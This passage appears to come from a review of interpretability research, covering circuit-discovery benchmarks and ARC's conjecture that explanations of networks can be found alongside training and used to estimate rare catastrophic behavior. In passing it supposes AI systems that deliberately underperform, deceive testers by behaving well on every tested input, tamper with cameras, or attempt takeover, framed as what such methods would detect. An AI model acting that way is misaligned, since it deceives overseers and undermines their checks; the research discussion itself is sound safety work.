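The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, while the other two came from smaller models. All four were still far from arbitrary. The GPT-2 circuits, for example, were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model.

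Some circuits that people found by hand are not minimal, but this doesn't show that better ones are hard to find. Shi and colleagues used a simple heuristic, removing connections starting with those that mattered least. This cut about half of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

### Many circuits for one behavior

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to list every circuit. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that each performed the task perfectly on their own. They then counted the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting the neurons' activations. They found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible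 with one another.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits. These counts can include circuits that aren't minimal, so many may be the same mechanism with different superfluous parts. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models use the same neurons for many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations per behavior than we would expect from their size.

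However, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found very different circuits for the same task in GPT-2. The researchers used gradient descent to choose which connections to keep, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each got every indirect-object prompt right with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit, which is close to what chance would give. As the search continued to 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and could still find good circuits when any one of those three was excluded.

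Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid mechanism among many, but another of their measurements suggests a weaker conclusion. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the second circuit needs the few connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes with it. If the rest of the model interferes, the second circuit shows one way to perform the task with GPT-2's parts, but not necessarily how GPT-2 performs it.

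Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, and the researchers varied how common the words in it were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which would usually suggest different mechanisms. But each circuit worked about as well on words from the other group, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules, so the tests weren't insensitive.

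The way researchers test a circuit can hide such patterns. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, instead of only those the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

In other cases, differences between circuits reflect differences in behavior. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number. To avoid the intractable search for an exact circuit, Sun scored each connection in the model gemma-2-2b by the effect of ablating it alone. No two types gave identical scores, and the types formed about five groups. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different group from those with the shorter number first. For some pairs of lengths, swapping the two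 numbers also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%, so it had apparently not learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if two circuits agree on every input, either will do for prediction. The danger is that they agree only on the inputs someone has tested, which is called an interpretability illusion. A related worry is that patching can activate a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. Defenders of one patching method replied that its explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model. That answers the practical objection but doesn't show that the explanations describe how the model normally works.

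### Benchmarks of automated search

The best evidence for optimism comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares automatic methods on four tasks and four models with up to 8 billion weights. Each method ranks the model's connections. The benchmark then uses the highest-ranked connections to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures how far each circuit's behavior is from the full model's. The overall score is the average distance across sizes, so zero is best.

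The best method on average, called EAP-IG-inputs, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. It did far better than random rankings on Llama 3.1, the largest model:

| Task | Random ranking | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colors | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Easy science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 |
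| Harder science questions | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Heuristics thus find good circuits for simple, well-studied tasks and somewhat worse ones for more realistic tasks. Even a low, near-perfect score doesn't guarantee that the smallest circuits, which would be the easiest to understand, are faithful, because circuits with at least 20% of the connections account for 80% of the score. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% of the connections and were perfect from 2% upward would still score about 0.015.

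Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model they had trained to perform the indirect-object task with a known circuit. EAP-IG-inputs ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it only 71% of the time. The best method reached 81%, and guessing would give 50%. Methods that reproduce a model's behavior almost perfectly can therefore still misidentify many of the parts responsible.

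Measuring each connection's effect exactly, instead of estimating it, didn't reliably help. For the indirect-object task, exact patching scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many at once.

Search methods are still improving. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program that was trained on twelve behaviors to remove connections. It then found faithful circuits for other behaviors without a new search for each. If that works on larger models, programs may be able to learn circuit search through training.

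Other results show that current methods miss circuits that exist. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits of equal size in GPT-2 for several variants of the indirect-object prompts, then tested every circuit on every variant. One method's circuit for simple two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The same method's circuit for sentences with filler text scored 0.33 on the simple sentences, so a better circuit for the simple sentences existed, and the method had failed to find it when searching on them directly.

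### What the failures are evidence of

Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easier to interpret than the worst case, and cite the tests by Shi and colleagues among other evidence. They add that people often underestimate how strictly complexity limits the performance of heuristics on intractable problems.

The later benchmarks weaken Adolfi and colleagues' argument but don't refute it. If trained networks resembled the worst case, circuits chosen by quick gradient-based rankings should not match a model's behavior so closely on several tasks. Many of the failures also have causes other than intractability, such as hand-built circuits that nobody had pruned, tests that kept unselected connections, and methods that considered one connection at a time. However, the benchmarks measure faithfulness on inputs similar to those used in the search, and they can't show how close a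 circuit is to the smallest possible one, because finding the smallest one is the hard problem.

The comparison with training is weakest where it assumes that interpretability has an equally good measure of success. Gradient descent works partly because lower loss on held-out data usually means a better network. Faithfulness is a less reliable sign of a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined 1,680 circuits that four search methods produced for 14 tasks. Even when two circuits were the same size and came from the same method, the one with the better faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on held-out inputs. More computing power won't fix that if the search is optimizing the wrong quantity.

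## The case that an explanation can be found alongside training

The tests of published circuits showed that a search can score well on faithfulness and still pick out the wrong parts. ARC, the nonprofit behind the backdoor game, proposes judging an explanation instead by how accurately a computer can use it to predict a network's average behavior. Its researchers want to build the explanation during training rather than afterward, and they conjecture that this would take at most a fixed multiple of the computation used for training. If they are right, interpreting a network is not much harder than training it, even as models grow.

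### Two searches in parallel

Paul Christiano made the original argument in 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* If researchers had a precise definition of an explanation and a quick way to check one, finding explanations would be a search problem, like training. GPT-3, for example, is a language model with 175 billion weights. An explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output might need as many as 175 billion numbers. Nobody could read that explanation, but a search for it would have no more possibilities to cover than a search for the weights.

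The argument is simplest for exhaustive search. A 20-bit network has about a million possible settings, and so does a 20-bit explanation, so trying every explanation takes about as many steps as trying every network. Local search makes small random changes to a network and keeps those that lower the loss. To find the explanation alongside the network, each change to the network must require an equal or smaller change to the explanation. Christiano thinks an argument that worked for local search would probably extend to gradient descent, which is harder to analyze.

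However, search time depends on how common good solutions are, as well as on the number of possibilities. If one in a thousand settings of the 20-bit network works, random search finds one after about a thousand tries. If only one 20-bit explanation fits that network, finding it takes about a million tries. Good settings are common in a large network, so the parallel-search argument also requires good explanations to be about as common. Each explanation must be quick to check too, but checking took most of the computation in the search for sufficient reasons.

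Christiano himself gives a counterexample to the premise that explanations are no larger than models. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a rule about their neighbors, which can be written in about 200 bits. The rule produces patterns such as gliders, which travel across the grid, and a correlation between distant cells may be explained only by the behavior of one particular pattern. If that pattern covers 250 cells, describing it can take 250 bits. A random search for the pattern could then take 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as many tries as a random search for the rule. This ratio grows without limit as the patterns get larger.

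Christiano's answer is to search for gliders among random cells instead. Gliders can cause a noticeable correlation only if they often arise by chance when the simulation starts from random cells. So a search that uses as much computation on random cells as the simulation does should find gliders about as quickly. He therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. He considered this plausible but had found neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

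The explanations also have to be specific enough to distinguish different causes of the same result. Suppose a model often predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It may be predicting that a person will be in front of the camera, or that someone will tamper with it. An explanation that covers both cases equally well doesn't help with safety. Christiano points out that if no efficient method can tell the cases apart, AI safety has a deeper problem than interpretability, because even a detector trained on perfectly labeled examples would fail.

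A small test case comes from number theory. Some quick tests for prime numbers accept every prime but also accept a few other numbers, such as 561, which pass for a different reason. Christiano asked whether a mechanical procedure could turn such a test into one that rejects these exceptions.

### Estimating rare events from structure

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* gave this research a more concrete goal. It starts from a simple plan for safety training. A developer builds a detector that labels each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. One process then searches for situations in which the model is likely to cause a catastrophe, while another adjusts the model to make catastrophe less likely there. Both processes need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The obvious way to get one, running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes,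 takes far too long if catastrophes are rare.

Knowing how the model and the detector work can help. Suppose the detector gives 1 only if three separate things are true of the output. Each is true one time in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total.

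These are rough estimates, because a one-in-a-million event has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 100 million runs, but direct sampling would need about 10²⁰ for the same precision, so the advantage is just as large.

The saving in computation depends entirely on the events being independent. If a hidden common cause made all three occur together one time in a trillion, the estimate would be a million times too low, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The evidence for independence has to come from analyzing the network, and ARC calls the result of that analysis an explanation.

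A person can easily understand this example, but ARC expects most of the structure in real networks to be too complex for anyone to understand fully. Its explanations would be written in a formal language and might be as large and unreadable as the network itself. An algorithm would use them to produce estimates. According to ARC, almost all other interpretability research aims instead to give people a partial understanding.

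In the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano applies this idea to a chess program. With a good explanation, a computer could estimate how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. If the program deliberately played badly in some games, the estimated probability of winning those games would be lower, even though the explanation wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess or ever contain the statement that the program isn't trying to win.

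Christiano hopes to detect an attempted takeover in the same way. One would estimate the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong, and that estimate should jump when the attempt begins. This wouldn't work if the system could hide the evidence from any investigation.

The main hardness theorems about circuits and sufficient reasons don't apply to ARC's goal. Those theorems are about finding the smallest explanation, or a guarantee that holds for every input. ARC's explanations can be as large as the network, and they only have to predict averages.

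### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that an estimator with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as random sampling. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Its formal statement uses the following symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M_θ | The network, with architecture M and weights θ |
| x | A random input, written in bits |
| c | The context, a second set of random bits that determines which question the estimator must answer |
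| π | The explanation |
| G_M | The estimator, an algorithm that predicts the network's average output |
| ε | The tolerance: a smaller value demands more accuracy and allows more time |
| Time(M_θ) | The computation needed to run the network once |

The network can include a catastrophe detector. It can also include a program that turns random bits into realistic inputs, so the principle isn't limited to noise.

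According to the principle, every architecture M has an estimator G_M such that, for any weights θ, there is an explanation π of size |π| ≤ O(|θ|) that meets three requirements for every ε > 0:

1. G_M(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
2. E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

Here O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", E_x and E_c are averages over random inputs and contexts, and Var_x is the variance of the output over random inputs. The time and error limits match those of random sampling with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take. For a network that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, so the squared error can then average at most 0.000025, which is a typical error of 0.005.

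The context prevents the estimator from just copying the network's average output from π. A 100-bit context allows about 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for an explanation the size of the network to answer in advance. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because some might contain a complicated program for the network to run, and an explanation written beforehand couldn't describe every such program.

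ARC hasn't formally defined "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones.

Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n input bits suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would correct the original estimate only for those 100 inputs unless it had a structural reason to extend the correction to others. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't give 1 until it has that explanation. Not extrapolating from tested inputs alone is important for safety because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone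 tests.

ARC's intuition is that such a cautious method could match sampling because a reliable difference between a prediction and the truth must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple analysis predicts 50%. Sampling reveals the difference after about 10,000 runs.

One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 only if all three bits are 1, which happens one time in eight. Ignoring the repeated x₂ and treating the two halves as independent gives one in sixteen. If an explanation includes the repetition, the estimator can correct its prediction without running the circuit.

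Alternatively, only the first 10 bits might affect the output, and the circuit might by chance output 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then be that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can use its time to try all 1,024 combinations.

The same example shows why ARC claims only that an estimator can match sampling, not that it can always do much better. If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and assume the others are split evenly. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that from 512 random samples, which is a modest improvement. ARC expects the advantage to be much larger for trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

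### Train and explain

An explanation is of practical use only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T starts from a random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the random choices of training data, and produces the weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces the explanation E(s). The conjecture is that for every T there is a suitable E with

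Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The estimator must again match sampling, this time on average over training runs as well as contexts:

E_{c,s}[(G_M(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x(M_{T(s)}(c, x))].

As training adds structure to the weights, the explaining algorithm adds a description of it to π.

If the constant in the time limit is one, explaining at most doubles the total computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. If the constant is 20, the total is up to 21 times the computation used for training, which few developers would accept. The conjecture doesn't specify the constant, but it implies that the ratio of computation for explaining to computation for training stays below some fixed limit as training runs grow.

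The clique networks used to prove that finding small circuits is hard can also illustrate why it might help to watch a network being built. Suppose a program chooses 50 points, joins them all to one another to form a clique, adds many other points and random lines, and translates the graph into a network. Someone who watches the program run can write down the 50 points as it chooses them, while someone who sees only the finished network may have to search for the clique. ARC is betting that gradient descent also leaves a usable record of the structure it creates, even if the finished weights are as hard to analyze as obfuscated code.

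In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC's researchers extend the conjecture, arguing that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, provided we know how training or some other process selected the network's weights. They acknowledge that this is a bold claim. It would mean, for instance, that someone could reason about the rules of chess and two networks' strategies to estimate how often one would beat the other, without having them play.

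ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan to a mathematical proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, as it is at the start of training. ARC has already outperformed sampling in this case for some wide networks. The inductive step is a method for updating the explanation after each step of gradient descent. ARC does not yet have such a method and expects this step to be much harder than the base case.

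The explanation could be a compressed description of the weights. If the weights have structure that would mislead the estimator, knowing about that structure should allow a shorter description of them. The estimator could then treat the weights as a typical random sample from a more structured set.

ARC no longer thinks this works quite as stated. A network could begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, to its own weights. The structure that matters might then be in the function's output, and a compressed description of the weights would not capture it. Even without this problem, it is unclear whether a process running alongside training would have enough time to find the compressed description, as the train-and-explain conjecture requires.

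A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the organization did not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. Train and explain is therefore more a precise research target than a result supported by evidence.

### Explanations that the estimator can't check

ARC does not require the estimator to verify that an explanation is true. The train-and-explain principle guarantees accuracy on average over training runs, so anyone who knows that E works can rely on its output without checking each explanation.

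ARC's other reason is that some true statements about a network may have no short proof. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. The average is high only because of luck, so no structure in the network accounts for it. The explaining algorithm has access to the selection process and can record that these weights are unusually lucky. The estimator has to accept this record without checking it, because checking would require running the network many times.

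If ARC did require verification, it would have to give the estimator more time, raising the limit to

O(|θ| · Time(M_θ) / ε²).

The extra factor of |θ| allows for the possibility that someone selected the weights very carefully. Weights that take |θ| bits to write down have 2^|θ| possible settings. If each setting gave a completely random function, the average output of the most extreme one would be off by roughly √|θ| times the usual amount. The squared error would be roughly |θ| times as large, and reducing it to the usual level can take about |θ| times as many runs. For a model with a trillion weights, an estimate that would otherwise take 10,000 runs would take at least 10¹⁶. ARC doubts that anyone could do that many runs.

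Dropping verification weakens the link to Christiano's earlier argument. In 2022, he reasoned that finding explanations would be an ordinary search problem once there was a quick way to check them. Without such a check, the explaining algorithm can't try candidates until one passes, so it has to get the explanation right by following the training process.

### Which behaviors deserve an explanation

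A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 left because of doubts about the plan and later described them in detail. Some concern whether explanations always exist. ARC relies on a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. Mathematicians have a short, informal argument that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. But the theorist and others at ARC could find no comparable argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true.

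The theorist's main concern was how to decide which patterns a search should explain. Given "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". The full explanation involves American politics, which is outside the network, so the search should accept this pattern as a fact about the training data. But it must not accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, because deception could produce that pattern. The theorist saw no clear way to distinguish the two cases.

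Explaining a model could take far more computation than training it if the search for an explanation goes beyond what the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would normally count as better than one that listed them separately. A search that rewarded such explanations might use enormous amounts of computation rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and could run out of time before reaching the parts of the model that matter for safety.

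One suggested solution was to start from a catastrophe detector and work backward, explaining only the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. According to the theorist, nobody at ARC knew how to trace those parts.

A model's success is also hard to explain because it depends on the outside world. If a model solves problems by running code, fully explaining its success requires explaining why the programming tools work. If it hires people or builds another AI system, we may have to assume that they competently pursue their goals, just as we expect a shop to have food on its shelves without knowing how it got there. But if we only assume that an AI system is good at making the cameras show a diamond in its vault, we can't tell whether it protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

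Finding an explanation alongside training also has a practical problem, because companies often start from an existing model and train it further. If nobody ran the explaining algorithm during the original training, ARC might have to ask the company to retrain from scratch.

An early reply was that training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorize and which to derive from general principles. Gradient descent settles this by lowering the loss, and a well-chosen loss for explanations might do the same. The theorist objected that gradient descent only has to find whatever improves the model's predictions, whereas the search for an explanation must reliably uncover deception even when this simplifies nothing, while ignoring many other facts that don't affect the model's performance.

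ARC gave a more specific answer in 2026, after changing its plan. It now aims to explain all the structure a network has learned, rather than deciding which computations deserve an explanation. For a network with a trillion weights, the explanation would be roughly a trillion numbers, which the estimator could use to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice. The explanation would leave out details with no structure behind them, and the estimator would work those out with more computation time.

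ARC used to think it might have to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now thinks an estimator should be able to calculate how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing a set of games.

Reasoning about a network cannot reveal facts about the world, such as how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC accepts that such facts have to come from data. Training may have shaped a model's weights to look good to us, or even to deceive us, but the world has not been shaped that way unless someone has poisoned the data. ARC would therefore learn about the data from samples and analyze the model mechanistically.

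To keep the two apart, ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data from which the model's performance can be derived. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up few of a model's weights. The claim that a particular model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it without explanation.

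This answers the objection about gravity fairly well. If the explanation only has to cover what the network has learned, the search doesn't have to derive physics that the network hasn't learned. But the new goal is harder to reach, because the search must now account for all of the network's structure. ARC acknowledges that the plan is now more ambitious and that more of the difficulty lies in finding explanations at all.

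ARC's treatment of real data is also mostly untested. ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to learn and has spent little time on the details. In the exchange with the theorist, another ARC researcher agreed that no realistic safety application can avoid this problem, because any model capable enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data.

### A bet on how two costs grow

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he divided its plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. He calls this a bold hypothesis about how the difficulty of finding and explaining grows, and thinks it is less than 50% likely to be true.

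Christiano is optimistic mainly because of the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of interesting patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds much more complex patterns, and he hopes it can also find their explanations once researchers know how to set up the search.

The history supports the first bet better than the second. Mathematicians eventually found explanations, but explaining a pattern sometimes took much more work than noticing it. Some patterns that are visible in a short table of numbers took generations to explain. Mathematicians also work on patterns simple enough for a person to notice, and these may be easier to explain than the patterns gradient descent finds.

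Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that broadly surpass people make its work obsolete. Besides finding explanations with little compute, these goals include handling real data and answering questions that sampling can't. The theorist who left ARC put the ambitious plan's chance of success at roughly zero and recalled that colleagues there usually estimated 10% to 20%. So even the people most committed to the idea that an explanation can be found alongside training think the full plan will probably fail.

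Christiano also thinks that if ARC is wrong, there is a good chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose compute needs grow faster than those of training. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

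## What small and random networks show about finding explanations

ARC's conjecture covers networks of every size, but researchers can test the idea behind it most precisely on random or very small networks. If finding and using structure takes a lot of computation even there, there is little hope of doing it in language models. So far, ARC can predict the behavior of wide random networks with little computation, but it has failed to explain a trained network with 432 weights.

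### Predicting a random network without running it

In 2026, ARC published a method that estimates a random network's average output without running the network. The networks are multilayer perceptrons with the same number of neurons, n, in every layer, and n is called the width. Each input is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The method receives the weights of one network and has to estimate that network's average output, not the average across random networks.

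The method, cumulant propagation, carries statistics about the activations, called cumulants, forward from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, such as lopsidedness, and are all zero if the distribution is exactly normal. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its total is close to normally distributed and a few low-order cumulants describe it well.

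Each layer requires two steps. The first follows the weighted sums. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and two hidden neurons compute

a = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂
b = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂

Both sums have mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

The second step follows these values through the ReLU. If a value is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its mean after the ReLU is

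μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. For a, this gives 0.399. The ReLU removes the negative half of the values, so the average square falls from 1 to 0.5, and the new variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The figures for b are the same.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, a) − 0.5 · max(0, b). Its mean is 0.199 and its variance is 0.341 + 0.25 × 0.341 = 0.426. If we treat this sum as normal and apply the formula again, the estimated mean after the second ReLU is 0.372. The exact mean is 0.323. The estimate is about 15% too high because a sum of only two terms isn't close to normal. The approximation improves when hundreds of neurons contribute, and tracking higher-order cumulants corrects much of the remaining error.

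Most pairs of neurons in a real network have a small covariance, which the ReLU shrinks. To estimate the new covariance, the method multiplies the old one by the fraction of the time each neuron is active. If a and b had a covariance of 0.1, the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, close to the exact 0.0258. The same shortcut fails for variances, where it would give 0.25 instead of 0.341, so ARC calculates such terms separately. Without this correction and a related one, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

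### Cost and accuracy compared with sampling

Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to an order K that the user chooses. A higher K takes more computation, but the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε². *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, if ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

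The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling when K was 4. The advantage was smaller when measured by running time, because ARC hadn't optimized its code.

The main weakness of ARC's methods is that they lose accuracy as networks get deeper. ARC conjectures that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If K is 3, doubling the depth would multiply the error by eight, whereas sampling does not get less accurate with depth. ARC invited others to improve on its methods in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, starting with networks of eight layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised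 the number to 32, with a computing budget equal to about 65,000 runs of the network.

It is hard to tell from the published entries how much of the depth problem the contestants solved. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own, but almost none of those 864 had a public description.

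Cumulant propagation has a particular advantage with rare events. To test this, ARC replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. Each method could use about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For probabilities below 1 in 5,695, sampling is worse than guessing zero, because it usually finds no cases and greatly overestimates the probability when it does find one. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives until the events were almost 10,000 times rarer.

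The third-order cumulants account for much of this success. They describe how lopsided a distribution is, which strongly affects how often extreme values occur. A method that assumed a normal distribution did much worse. Estimating the cumulants from samples was less accurate than calculating them from the weights.

### Why random weights are the easy case

In a network with random weights, high-order relationships among the neurons tend to be weak, because nothing has selected the weights to work together in unusual ways. Training can make these relationships strong, and a method that tracks only means and covariances can miss them. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are random bits, then x₁ XOR x₂ is independent of each of them, so all the covariances are zero, even though any two of the three bits determine the third.

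Third-order cumulants would reveal that relationship, but a trained network might compute the XOR of nine bits, which shows up only at the tenth order. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and about 4 × 10¹⁷ tenth-order ones. No computer could track them all, so the method would need a way to identify the ones that matter. ARC hopes that an explanation built up during training could provide this.

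ARC has made some progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent trains only the output weights and the other weights stay random. It approximates the network by a polynomial in the inputs, rather than using ordinary cumulant propagation, which it doesn't expect to work even here. The polynomial's coefficients are the explanation, and ARC believes it can learn them alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then add up an infinite series based on these coefficients. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input, but it was still looking for a faster method for other cases.

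If the method works, the time needed to find the explanation will be proportional to the length of the training run, as the conjecture requires. The results for random networks provide much less evidence about this ratio, because those networks were never trained and the estimator needs no explanation besides the weights. These results show that analyzing weights can take less computation than sampling outputs, but they don't show that finding structure created by training takes little computation.

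An earlier test on trained language models favored sampling, though a more sophisticated kind. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes experiments at ARC on small transformers with one to four layers. The methods had to estimate how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token, when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had enough computation to run the model about 100,000 times.

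The best method that used the models' internals split each final hidden state into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, so n runs could yield n² artificial states. This worked better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which chooses inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that choice. The recombination method analyzed only the last layer, and Hilton hopes to develop methods that make much more use of the earlier ones.

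### Tiny networks that resist explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on those that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and update their hidden neurons using the same weights at each step.

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Has ARC explained it? |
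|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

For ARC, explaining one of these networks means estimating its accuracy from its weights. The smallest network has to find the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC could build a perfect network for this by hand. After it reads x₁ and x₂, its hidden neurons hold max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The first is positive when x₁ is smaller, and the second is positive when x₂ is smaller.

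The trained network does almost the same thing. Its answer depends on whether a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ is positive, where the positive coefficients a₁ and a₂ vary across six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, any difference between the coefficients is harmless because it pushes the result toward the right answer. In the other two, a difference could cause mistakes, but the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, which happens about once in 13,000 pairs. Calculating this error rate takes a handful of operations, while estimating it as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

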